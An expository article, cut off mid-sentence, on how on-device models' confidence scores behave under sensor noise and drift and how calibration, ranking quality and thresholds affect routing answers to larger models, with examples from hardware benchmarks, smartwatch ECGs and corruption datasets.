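# Confidence estimates of on-device models under sensor noise, and their use in routing

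## What does a small model's confidence score mean, and why do devices act on it?

An edge model is a machine-learning model small enough to run on the device that collects the data, such as a microcontroller, wristband, camera or phone. Running the model there saves the time, energy and bandwidth of sending raw data over a network, and it keeps private data on the device. However, an edge model makes more mistakes than a larger model running on a server, so many systems use both. The edge model processes every input, and a rule then either accepts its answer or defers, which means passing the input to a larger model or a person. The choice between accepting and deferring is called routing. Most routing rules rely on one number, the confidence score that the edge model attaches to its answer. The model computes the score and the answer together from the same sensor reading, so a noisy or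 drifting sensor can degrade both.

*The Case for Hierarchical Deep Learning Inference at the Network Edge* (Al-Atat, Moothedath and colleagues, 2023) considers a vibration sensor on the bearing of an electric motor, using recordings of healthy bearings and of bearings with nine kinds of fault. An eight-layer neural network can name the fault with 99.6% accuracy, but it does not fit on the sensor, and streaming 48,000 two-byte readings a second to a server takes 768 kilobits per second for every bearing. The sensor can instead average each batch of 4,096 readings. If the average is below 0.07, the sensor treats the bearing as normal and sends nothing. Otherwise it sends the readings to the network on the server. In the recordings, this threshold separated healthy bearings from faulty ones without a mistake. Since bearings run normally for hundreds or thousands of hours, the sensor almost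 never has to transmit.

The sensor has too little memory for the large network. A typical microcontroller has 128 kB of working memory and 1 MB of flash storage, compared with 4 GB and 64 GB in a phone, according to Saha, Sandha and Srivastava (2022) in *Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Hardware*. It draws 0.1 to 0.3 watts, while the phone's processor draws 8. Some chips have even less memory and storage. In *UR2M*, which describes a system that detects health events on wearables, Jia, Kwon and colleagues list a $2 microcontroller with 64 kB of working memory and 128 kB of storage.

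### From logits to a confidence score

An average vibration level happens to separate healthy bearings from faulty ones. Nothing so simple will recognise a spoken word or an object in a photograph, so there the edge model is itself a neural network, and the routing rule needs some indication of when its answer is wrong. A network that sorts inputs into $K$ classes ends by computing $K$ raw scores called logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, which can take any value. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

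$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The network's answer is the class with the largest softmax probability $p_k$, and that probability is the usual confidence score. For example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the confidence is 0.84. Doubling every logit raises the confidence to 0.98 without changing the order of the classes. The softmax formula does not guarantee that answers with confidence 0.84 are correct 84% of the time.

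Training does not guarantee that confidence matches accuracy either. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, pointed out that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence. On a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they found that the average confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy, while that of a more accurate 110-layer network was far higher than its accuracy. A small network's confidence is not necessarily reliable, though. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, cites later work in which a network's structure mattered more than its size, and in which some recent large designs were among the best at matching confidence to accuracy.

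Entropy is the main alternative to the largest softmax probability. It uses all the outputs:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy of a model's output probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability, and largest when every class has the same share. Outputs of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have the same largest probability as outputs of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but their entropies (with natural logarithms) are 0.67 and 0.95. Whether the largest probability or the entropy better predicts an error depends on the network and the task.

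A single confidence score has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the data, as when a handwritten digit could be a 1 or a 7, and more training examples would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, as when a kind of input is missing from its training set, and more data would reduce it.

### Calibration, and how to measure it

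A confidence score is calibrated if it agrees with actual accuracy: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. A single prediction is either right or wrong, so a confidence of 0.7 always misses by 0.3 or by 0.7. Calibration is therefore a property of a collection of predictions, and it holds only for the conditions under which someone collected them.

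The reliability diagram is the standard way to show calibration. To draw one, an engineer runs the model on labelled examples, sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. If the model is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the model is overconfident, since it is right less often than its scores imply, and points above it mean the model is underconfident. The basic diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap between accuracy and confidence in one bin may affect a handful of inputs or most of them.

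Expected calibration error (ECE) takes account of this by weighting each gap by the bin's share of the predictions. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

where acc is the accuracy in the bin and conf its average confidence. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions. It gives 600 of them a confidence of 0.95, and 540 of these are correct, an accuracy of 0.90. It gives the other 400 a confidence of 0.60, and 220 are correct, an accuracy of 0.55. Each bin has a gap of 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05.

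Because the formula takes absolute values, an ECE of 0.05 could come from either an overconfident or an underconfident model. Errors can also cancel within a bin, a problem Lane describes for groups of inputs that differ in accuracy. For example, a camera's predictions at confidence 0.8 might be correct 90% of the time during the day and 70% of the time at night. On a test set with equal numbers of day and night predictions at that confidence, the bin would appear perfectly calibrated even though the camera is overconfident at night.

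The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{p}_i - o_i)^2$$

The 1,000 predictions above have a Brier score of 0.1555, where lower is better. This score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, here 0.0025. Resolution measures how much the groups' accuracies vary around the overall accuracy of 0.76, here 0.0294. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy and is 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.1824. The gap between confidence and accuracy adds little to the total in this example. Most of the total arises because the model is often wrong and its confidence separates right from wrong predictions only moderately well.

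### Ranking quality is a different property

Ranking quality is how well a score places correct predictions above wrong ones, whatever its numerical values. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the score ranks predictions no better than chance, and 1 means every correct prediction scores higher than every wrong one.

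A score can be well calibrated but useless for ranking predictions, or the reverse. Suppose three different scores are assigned to each of the same 1,000 predictions, 760 of which are correct.

| Confidence score | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or 0.60, as in the example above | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.156 |
| 0.76 for every prediction | 0 | 0.50 | 0.182 |
| 0.99 for every correct prediction, 0.98 for every wrong one | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.231 |

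The constant score is perfectly calibrated but useless for routing, because any threshold accepts or defers every answer. The score in the last row is badly overconfident and has the worst Brier score of the three, yet a threshold of 0.985 would accept every correct answer and defer every wrong one. An engineer who chose a score by ECE or Brier score alone would reject the only one that routes perfectly.

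Real models also show that a confidence score can be poorly calibrated yet rank answers well, or the reverse. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared ways of scoring the answers of a two-billion-parameter language model. When they prompted the model to give its own confidence, the scores had an ECE of 0.07 but ranked answers little better than chance, and they took only eight distinct values across 10,705 answers. A small classifier trained on the model's internal state had a much worse ECE, 0.22, but an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.88, and it let them accept the largest share of answers at high accuracy targets. In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026), a study of groups of language models that deliberate together, average confidence was 0.790 against an accuracy of 0.518, but the AUROC was still 0.721.

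It is easier to make a score's values match the observed accuracy than to make the score better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling the score using labelled examples can do the first, but rescaling that preserves the order of the scores cannot do the second.

### The basic routing rule

How much each property matters depends on how the device uses the score. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer costs 1, acting on a right answer costs nothing, deferral costs $b$ (somewhere between 0 and 1), and the larger model is always right. Let $q$ be the probability that the edge model's answer to the present input is correct. Accepting the answer then costs $1 - q$ on average, and deferring costs $b$ whatever the answer was. Deferral is the cheaper choice when

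$$1 - q > b, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q < 1 - b.$$

With a deferral penalty of 0.2, the device should defer whenever its answer has less than an 80% chance of being correct. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) traces this rule to a 1970 paper by Chow on classifiers that may decline to answer.

Real costs are measured in milliseconds, joules or money. In *Online Algorithms for Hierarchical Inference in Deep Learning applications at the Edge*, Moothedath, Champati and Gross (2023) convert them to the same form by subtracting the cost of a correct local answer from all three costs, then dividing by the difference in cost between a wrong local answer and a correct one. If a correct local answer costs 2 units, deferral 5 and a wrong answer 32, then $b$ is 3/30, or 0.1, and the threshold is 0.9. They also defend the assumption that the larger model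 is always right, on the grounds that the device has no access to the truth and can at most aim to agree with the larger model. Larger models do err, and their errors shift the threshold.

The rule uses $q$, but the device has only its confidence score. If the score is calibrated, the two are equal, and the engineer can calculate the threshold directly from the costs. If the score is miscalibrated but a higher score still means a higher chance of being correct, a best threshold still exists, but the engineer has to find it by trying thresholds on labelled data. Chattopadhyay, Sutar and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Regret and Low-Complexity Learning for Hierarchical Inference*, checked this weaker condition on standard image collections. Accuracy rose with the largest softmax probability, with rare exceptions, for two large networks and for ShuffleNet V2, a very compact one.

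With a deferral cost of 0.5, the best threshold is 0.5 if the confidence score is calibrated, but it can be higher or lower if the score is not. Al-Atat and colleagues trained a 0.45 MB network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network was overconfident. Its correct answers outnumbered its wrong ones only above a confidence of about 0.6, and the best threshold they found was 0.607. Moothedath and colleagues found that a compressed network of the MobileNet family reached this point at about 0.45 on a different set of photographs. A threshold of 0.5 would accept too many answers from the first network and too few from the second.

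Even the best threshold, 0.607, failed to defer 1,577 of the 0.45 MB network's 3,742 errors on 10,000 test images. On its own, the network classified 62.58% of the images correctly. With the threshold, it deferred 3,550 images to a server model with 95% accuracy, and the accuracy of the whole system rose to 83.52%. The deferred images included 1,385 that the network had classified correctly. If each error counts as 1 and each deferral as 0.5, the total penalty was 3,423, only about 9% below the 3,742 for accepting every answer. Sending every image to the server would have given 5,500. At this threshold, deferring some images beats both accepting every answer and sending every image only when the penalty for a deferral is between roughly 0.18 and 0.59.

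### What cascades gain on real hardware

A cascade is a small model followed by a larger one that sees only the deferred inputs. Abstract costs don't settle whether a cascade is worth building, so *Exploring the Boundaries of On-Device Inference* (Behera, Daubaris and colleagues, 2024) took measurements on five devices, from an Arduino Nano with 256 kB of memory to a Jetson Orin Nano with its own graphics processor. The paper's best-known result comes from classifying CIFAR-10 images on a Raspberry Pi 4B, a credit-card-sized computer. The Pi ran ResNet-8, a network small enough for microcontrollers, and reached a larger vision transformer on a server over local Wi-Fi. A small logistic regression replaced the plain threshold, using ResNet-8's softmax outputs to predict whether its answer was correct.

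| Raspberry Pi 4B, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Time per image | Device energy per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 alone | 86.97% | 1.63 ms | 6.22 mJ |
| ResNet-56 alone | 93.53% | 14.36 ms | 55.59 mJ |
| ResNet-8 with deferral | 95.9% | 3.82 ms | 12.55 mJ |
| Every image sent to the server | 98.77% | 9.68 ms | 27.67 mJ |

The cascade was more accurate than ResNet-56, a larger network that also runs on the Pi, and used 73% less time and 77% less energy. The first version of the paper gives ResNet-56's accuracy as 93.7%, and the revised text gives 93.53% for the compressed copy that ran on the Pi. The journal version, *Exploring the boundaries of on-device inference* (Prasad Behera, Daubaris and colleagues, 2025), reports the same savings.

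ResNet-56 is a weak baseline, though, because sending every image to the server was also faster, more accurate and less energy-intensive than running ResNet-56 on the Pi. Compared with sending every image, the cascade loses almost three points of accuracy but saves about 61% of the time and 55% of the device's energy, which is still a good trade for a battery-powered device. The timings imply that the Pi deferred about 23% of the images. ResNet-8 is wrong on only 13%, so the Pi sent at least about 10% of all images to the server even though ResNet-8 had classified them correctly. A confidence score that ranked correct predictions above wrong ones more reliably would reduce these unnecessary transfers.

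The bargain depends on the ratio between local computing and sending, and on some of the devices it disappeared:

- On ImageNet, a much harder set with 1,000 classes, the smallest suitable network took 228 ms on the Pi, while sending the image to the server took 29 ms. Running the edge model first only added delay, and deferring everything was best.
- The Jetson ran ResNet-56 in 0.64 ms, against 1.87 ms for the cascade. If 90% accuracy was enough, it had no reason to defer.
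- Over Bluetooth, the only link the Arduino has, the Pi needed 177 ms and 395 mJ to transmit one small image, against 2.65 ms and 7.39 mJ over Wi-Fi. At a deferral rate of 23%, the radio alone would cost more time and energy than running ResNet-56 locally.

A cascade also runs the edge model on every input, including those it then defers. Behera and colleagues reduced this computation with early exit, which adds an output part-way through a network so that easy inputs can stop there. In ResNet-8 they placed the extra output after the fifth convolutional layer and let an image stop if its largest softmax probability reached 0.69. Combined with deferral, this cut the average time on the Pi from 3.82 to 2.71 ms and the energy from 12.55 to 9.00 mJ, with the threshold set to keep overall accuracy at 90%. For ResNet-56, with two early exits, the time fell by 60%. Early exit without deferral did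 not reach 90% accuracy at any threshold. With both methods, the device checks confidence at the early exit and again at the end, but a wrong answer that scores high enough at the early exit is accepted without the second check.

These experiments used real devices, a real radio link and real power readings, but the images came from the validation sets of standard datasets instead of a live camera, with no artificial noise or blur added. The logistic regression had also learned when to defer from training images in the same dataset. The 95.9% accuracy and the 23% deferral rate therefore describe a device whose inputs resemble its training data.

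## How does uncertainty get into sensor data, and can the device measure it?

A reading passes through several steps before it reaches an on-device model, and each step can add error. A transducer turns light, sound pressure or acceleration into a voltage. Circuits amplify and filter the voltage, an analogue-to-digital converter rounds it to a whole number, and software turns that number into a pixel value or a temperature. The model usually receives only this final value, so if a good sensor and a failing one produce the same value, the model's confidence score is the same for both.

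### What goes wrong between the world and the model

The same six kinds of error occur in very different sensors.

| Error | Camera | Microphone | Body-worn motion sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Photon counts vary between exposures | Electronic hiss | Electronic noise, a rattling strap |
| Wrong settings | Too much or too little exposure | Gain so high that loud sounds clip | Range too small for a hard impact |
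| Drift | Black level shifts with temperature | Sensitivity changes with age and humidity | Zero point shifts with temperature |
| Differences between units | Lens, image-processing chip | Response to each frequency | Position on the body |
| Missing data | Dropped frames | Gaps in wireless audio | Flat battery, lost radio link |
| Timing | Movement during the exposure | Sampling clock too fast or slow | Several clocks out of step |

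*Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (Mohammadi, Honari et al., 2026) divides the noise in a raw photograph into four parts. Shot noise occurs because light arrives as separate photons, so the count varies from one exposure to the next. The typical variation is the square root of the count, so it is about 1% of the count for a pixel that collects 10,000 photons and 10% for one that collects 100. Read noise comes from the electronics, banding noise shifts whole rows of pixels together, and quantization noise comes from rounding.

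All four average out to zero over many exposures, but black-level error does not. The black level is the value a sensor returns in complete darkness, and the camera subtracts a stored estimate of it from every pixel. The true level changes with temperature, exposure time and ISO (the camera's sensitivity setting), so the estimate can be slightly wrong. Software may brighten an image of a very dark scene 100 to 200 times, which turns this tiny error into a visible purple tint.

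After capture, a phone's image processor corrects colours, reduces noise and compresses the picture, and every manufacturer does this differently. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) mounted five phones in front of a screen in a darkened room and photographed the same images with each. They ran the same copy of MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, on all the photographs. Its accuracy was similar on every phone, between 59% and 64%, but for 14–17% of the images it was right on at least one phone's photograph and wrong on another's. Converting the same raw files with two different programs was enough to produce 14% disagreement, and saving files in different compressed formats produced almost 10%. The phones' processors and operating systems made no significant difference.

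A microphone's signal is also transformed before it reaches the model. In the keyword-spotting benchmark that Saha and colleagues describe, the model receives a grid of 49 time steps by 10 sound features instead of the raw waveform. One bad sample barely affects the grid, while a steady hum or an echoing room alters all of it. If the gain is too high, loud sounds exceed the converter's range and clip, and lowering the volume afterwards does not restore the original waveform.

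Body-worn sensors often lose data altogether. Fan, Jindal and Atapour-Abarghouei (2026), in *Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion*, simulated such losses in recordings of everyday activities from 19 sensor units with 113 channels. They measured macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives every activity equal weight. A standard transformer network's score fell by 1.6 points when scattered samples were missing, 8.3 when whole measurement axes were missing, and 5.6 when whole units were missing. The pattern of the loss matters as well as the amount, because neighbouring samples can fill a scattered gap but not replace a missing channel.

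A program also has to fill the gap with something. Zero is a poor choice because engineers usually rescale each channel to average zero, so a dead channel filled with zeros looks like an ordinary reading. Fan and colleagues therefore gave their network a second input that marks which values are present. Without this marker, the network's score when a whole type of sensor was missing fell from 91.6 to 83.2.

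Timing errors build up slowly. Suppose a wrist unit and an ankle unit each take 33 readings a second, and their clock rates differ by 50 parts per million. After ten minutes they are 30 milliseconds apart, which is about the time between readings. A model that relies on the wrist and ankle moving together would then receive mismatched pairs, although each unit's data would look normal on its own.

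### Sensor calibration and the cost of storing it in few bits

"Calibration" can refer to the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy, or to sensor calibration, which means comparing a sensor with a known reference to find the function that converts its raw readings into a physical quantity. Neither kind guarantees the other. A model trained on readings from a thermometer that reads two degrees too high can still have well-calibrated confidence, and a model can be overconfident even if its thermometer is perfect.

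Sensor calibration also introduces uncertainty. *Digital methods to quantify sensor output uncertainty in real time* (Kaparounakis and Stanley-Marbell, 2026) examines this in a low-cost thermal camera with 32 by 24 pixels. The camera's software uses 37 calibration parameters, four of which have a separate value for each pixel, to convert a raw reading such as 1496 into 159.35 °C. The manufacturer stores these parameters as small whole numbers to save memory. A stored 7 could have been anything from 6.5 to 7.5 before rounding, and the device has no record of the original value.

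The researchers pointed four of these cameras at an infrared reference source at 21 temperatures. They converted each raw reading to a temperature 500,000 times, each time drawing a new set of values that the stored parameters could have had before rounding. Since the raw reading stayed fixed, none of the spread in the results came from measurement noise. The standard deviation was 0.24 °C for central pixels at 20 °C and up to 1.75 °C for corner pixels at 100 °C. In the worst case, rounding could cause an error of 5.35 °C or more, although the manufacturer states an accuracy of ±3 °C. The researchers calculated these possible errors from real readings and did not measure them against the reference source.

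Averaging many readings would not remove the error from rounding the device's parameters, because the device uses the same rounded values each time. Storing the parameters with more bits would reduce it. In simulation, two extra bits per parameter reduced the uncertainty by 75% but increased the storage needed by 48%.

The uncertainty differs for every pixel and temperature, so a single figure on a data sheet cannot describe it. Repeating the conversion thousands of times on the device is too slow. Kaparounakis and Stanley-Marbell used two processors that can calculate with probability distributions as well as single numbers. The slower one drew about 17 milliwatts on average and took 4.7 seconds per pixel, compared with 204 seconds for equally accurate repeated sampling on the same chip. The faster one drew about 147 milliwatts and took 0.35 seconds instead of 33. If all 768 pixels took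 this long, one image would still need about an hour on the slower chip and four and a half minutes on the faster. Both researchers have a commercial interest in Signaloid, the company behind the technology.

They also tested whether the uncertainty helps find the edges of objects in thermal images. A standard edge detector treats small false temperature differences as edges, and in one scene it wrongly marked about 27 of the 768 pixels. The researchers ran the detector on many plausible versions of each image and kept only the edges that appeared in most of them. Across ten scenes, requiring an edge to appear in at least 80% of versions raised accuracy by 6 percentage points and precision (the share of marked edges that are real) by 46, but lowered sensitivity (the share of real edges found) by 17. The test used 500,000 repetitions per scene, far more than a small device could run.

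### Carrying input uncertainty through a model

If the device knows how uncertain a reading is, it can work out how uncertain the model's output should be. *Unified Uncertainties* (2024) describes two standard methods. The first uses the model's derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes with each input. For a model $f$ with inputs $x_i$ whose errors are independent and have standard deviations $\sigma_i$, the output's standard deviation $\sigma_y$ is approximately given by

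$$\sigma_y^2 \approx \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 \sigma_i^2$$

Suppose a model estimates the probability that a motor is overheating from its temperature $x$ alone:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x - 98)}}$$

At a reading of 100 °C, $p$ is 0.88 and its derivative, $p(1-p)$, is 0.105 per degree. If the reading has a standard deviation of 1.2 °C, the output's standard deviation is 0.105 × 1.2 = 0.13. At that temperature, 1.2 °C is between the average standard deviations for the thermal camera's central and corner pixels.

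The second method, Monte Carlo sampling, draws many plausible inputs, runs the model on each and measures the spread of the outputs. If the errors in this example follow a normal distribution, the average output is 0.83 and the standard deviation is 0.15. The derivative method gives a smaller spread and leaves the average at 0.88, because it treats a curved function as a straight line. The difference can matter for routing. A device that accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 would accept this answer, although about 30% of the plausible temperatures give a probability below 0.8.

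The formula also assumes the errors are independent. If a model averages 100 pixels and each has an independent error of 1 unit, the error of the average is 0.1 units. If a wrong black level shifts all 100 pixels by the same 1 unit, the average is also wrong by 1 unit. Handling shared errors requires knowing how the errors of every pair of inputs vary together, and few sensor makers publish that information.

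The accuracy of the straight-line approximation depends on the network and the size of the input error. *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models* (2025) compared a linearized network with 100,000 random samples and found the approximation surprisingly accurate. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) gives exact formulas for the mean and variance of a network with a single hidden layer. Sampling results moved closer to the formulas' values as the number of samples rose from a thousand to a million. The error of Monte Carlo sampling shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

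Running the model on many random samples is slow on a small device. On the Raspberry Pi that Behera and colleagues tested, 100 runs of ResNet-8 would take 163 milliseconds, while sending the image to the server took under 10. Another method, the unscented transform, replaces the random samples with carefully chosen ones. According to *Uncertainty Propagation in Deep Neural Network Using Active Subspace* (2019), it needs $2d+1$ runs for $d$ inputs. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 inputs, so it would need 6,145 runs, or about ten seconds on the Pi.

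Most deployed classifiers discard input uncertainty, and the extra computation is only one reason. A typical sensor's driver returns one number per channel without an error estimate, and a typical model has no input for one. Training sets rarely include error estimates either. On phones, the processing chip alters the noise before an app receives the picture, and Cidon and colleagues note that even "raw" photographs may have passed through some of its steps. An engineer who wanted to carry the uncertainty through the model would often have no error estimate to start from.

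### Rejecting a reading before the model classifies it

A signal-quality check is an alternative that needs less computation. Before the model runs, a short program looks for obvious faults, such as a signal stuck at one value, readings at the limit of the sensor's range, too many missing samples, or strong movement during a heart recording. If it finds one, the device can discard the reading or request another. The check can catch failures that the confidence score misses, but only those an engineer anticipated.

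Smartwatches that record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, cannot classify every recording. The wearer briefly touches the watch with the other hand, and software labels the trace as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke) or unclassifiable. Iqhrammullah, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation*, combined 18 studies and found that 15% of recordings were inconclusive, or 17% excluding one outlying study. The rate was 20% for the Apple Watch, 16% for the Withings ScanWatch and 14% for other brands.

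An "inconclusive" result can have causes other than a bad signal. Some watches do not classify a recording if the heart rate is outside a fixed range, which is 50 to 150 beats per minute on the Apple Watch and 50 to 100 on the ScanWatch. In *Smartwatch Electrocardiograms for Automated and Manual Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation*, an Apple Watch left 19 of 200 patients' recordings unclassified. Of these, 4 were labelled as poor recordings, 5 were outside the heart-rate limits, and 10 were simply inconclusive.

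Better software can often interpret ECG recordings that a device's own software rejects. *Reducing the burden of inconclusive smart device single-lead ECG tracings* compared algorithms on the same 824 recordings from four devices. The manufacturers' software called 16% of them inconclusive, compared with 1.2% for a newer algorithm. In the studies that Iqhrammullah and colleagues combined, human readers found about 3% of recordings difficult or impossible to interpret. Most rejected recordings would therefore have been worth deferring to a better reader, because the signal still contained the information.

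Watches also reject some patients' recordings more often than others'. In *Atrial Fibrillation Detection With an Analog Smartwatch*, the watch labelled 13% of recordings from patients with atrial fibrillation as noise, but at most one of the 113 from patients with a normal rhythm. In *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation*, Ahluwalia, Abbass and colleagues (2026) followed people who had been treated for atrial fibrillation. Of the first 1,093 recordings sent in for review, the Apple Watch had left 31% unclassified, and experts identified atrial fibrillation in 52% of those. Participants were more likely to send in abnormal or unclassified recordings, so 31% overstates the rate in daily use. The trial's totals for all recordings imply about 13%. *Continuous smartwatch monitoring after atrial fibrillation ablation* followed a smaller group at home and counted 185 inconclusive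 recordings out of 3,604, or 5%.

These refusals also affect reported accuracy. In the study of 200 patients, the watch correctly identified 87 of the 100 who had atrial fibrillation, mislabelled 7 as normal and left 6 unclassified. Its sensitivity is 87% if the unclassified recordings count as misses and 93% if they are left out. Published accuracy for any device with a quality check should therefore include the rejection rate.

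### Imitating faults with artificial corruptions

Collecting real sensor faults with correct labels is slow, so most research starts from clean data and damages it with software. The best-known datasets made this way are CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019. They apply 15 kinds of corruption to test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet: three kinds of random noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, changes in brightness and contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so every image yields 75 damaged versions with a known correct answer.

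Speech researchers similarly mix recorded background noise into clips from Speech Commands, a public collection of short spoken words, at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio. At 0 decibels the noise is as powerful as the speech, and at 20 decibels it has a hundredth of the power. Saha and colleagues list a development tool that can also add drift and dropout to training recordings, play them backwards or warp their timing.

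Researchers disagree about how well tests on synthetically corrupted images predict behaviour in the real world. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) collected 1,000 real blurry photographs and found that every technique that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on them. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that robustness to synthetic corruptions did not make models robust to real distribution shifts, and that training on one corruption often failed to help with others. The two results are compatible if artificial blur resembles real blur but not the other ways in which new photographs differ from old ones.

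Results for separate weather conditions support this explanation. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, using both artificial corruptions and real photographs taken in bad conditions. Models' average scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.76 (1 is a perfect correlation). The correlation was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog. It was 0.27 for night scenes, where the nearest artificial match was a change in brightness. Even a high correlation shows only that models which do well on one set tend to do well on the other. Accuracy could still be much lower on the real photographs, and the confidence scores could behave differently.

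### ImageNet-ES: changing the light and the camera instead

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, built a test set by varying how images were captured. They displayed 2,000 ordinary photographs from 200 classes on a large screen in a dark room and photographed the screen with a real camera, with two ceiling lamps either on or off. They used either automatic exposure, with five shots per image, or manual combinations of ISO, shutter speed (how long light reaches the sensor) and aperture (how wide the lens opens). The test half has 27 manual combinations, with ISO from 250 to 16,000, shutter times from 1/1000 to 1/4 of a second and apertures from f/5 to f/16. The full set, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

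| Model (parameters) | Original images | Automatic exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 (5 million) | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| ResNet-50 (26 million) | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| OpenCLIP-h (632 million) | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |

Automatic exposure reduced the accuracy of every model tested, and the two smaller models in the table did worse with it than with the average manual setting. Cameras set exposure for human viewers, but some of the settings that worked best for the models made pictures so bright that people struggled to recognise the subject. With the best setting, a 5-million-parameter network was more accurate than OpenCLIP-h with automatic exposure. The researchers used the correct answers to pick that setting, so the accuracy it gave is an upper limit for a device that has to choose its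 own camera settings.

Baek and colleagues also tested whether training on artificial corruptions prepares a model for real ones. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 in several ways and measured its accuracy on both kinds of corruption.

| Training images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, cropped and flipped | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| With strong digital distortions added | 57.4% | 49.1% |
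| With real captures added | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| With both added | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Training on digital distortions improved the model's score by 6.4 points on ImageNet-C, an artificial benchmark, but not at all on the real captures in ImageNet-ES. Training on real captures improved it by 6.2 points on ImageNet-ES and slightly on ImageNet-C. An engineer who checked only ImageNet-C would have wrongly concluded that digital distortions had made the model more robust to camera problems.

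Software corrupts a picture after a good exposure has recorded the scene, whereas a real underexposed or saturated photograph never contained the missing detail. *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tried to make up for bad exposures digitally. It added artificial changes of hue, saturation and brightness to seven methods that adapt CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to each new picture. Accuracy fell for all seven on ImageNet-ES photographs taken with automatic exposure.

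Artificial noise also tends to be too simple. It usually changes each pixel independently, whereas a real camera adds row patterns and shared offsets, which its processing chip then spreads across neighbouring pixels. Mohammadi and colleagues trained noise-removal networks on increasingly realistic simulated noise. Colours became more accurate each time they added row noise, rounding and finally black-level error, but a colour bias remained, even in a network trained with noise modelled on paired photographs from the target camera.

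The images in ImageNet-ES are photographs of a glowing flat screen, which doesn't cast shadows or reflect light as a solid object does. The dataset also doesn't cover drift over months or differences between cameras.

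## What happens to a small model's confidence when its input degrades?

When a sensor's readings degrade, an edge model's accuracy falls. Its confidence usually falls too, but by less, so the model becomes overconfident. The gap between confidence and accuracy depends on the network, its training and the kind of fault, and in some networks it shrinks as the readings degrade.

### Why noise can leave the softmax peaked

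Each layer of a neural network computes a set of numbers called features. The last layer multiplies the final features by its weights and adds a constant for each class to get the logits. Sensor noise changes the input, and therefore the features and the logits. The softmax computes the confidence from the differences between logits, so the confidence falls only if the noise brings the logits closer together. Suppose noise changes the logits from 3, 1 and 0 to 1, 3.2 and 0. The answer switches from the first class to the second, and the confidence rises from 0.84 to 0.87.

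In ordinary training, the loss falls when the network gives a high probability to the correct class of each training example. If all the examples are clean, the loss does not penalize high confidence on noisy inputs.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved an extreme version of the problem. A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and many networks consist of layers of such units. As long as the same units stay above zero, the whole network is a linear function of its input, with logits $z_k = v_k \cdot x + a_k$. Now multiply the input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$. Units switch on and off at first, but there are only finitely many patterns, and beyond some value of $\alpha$ the pattern stops changing. From then on, the confidence in the leading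 class $k$ is

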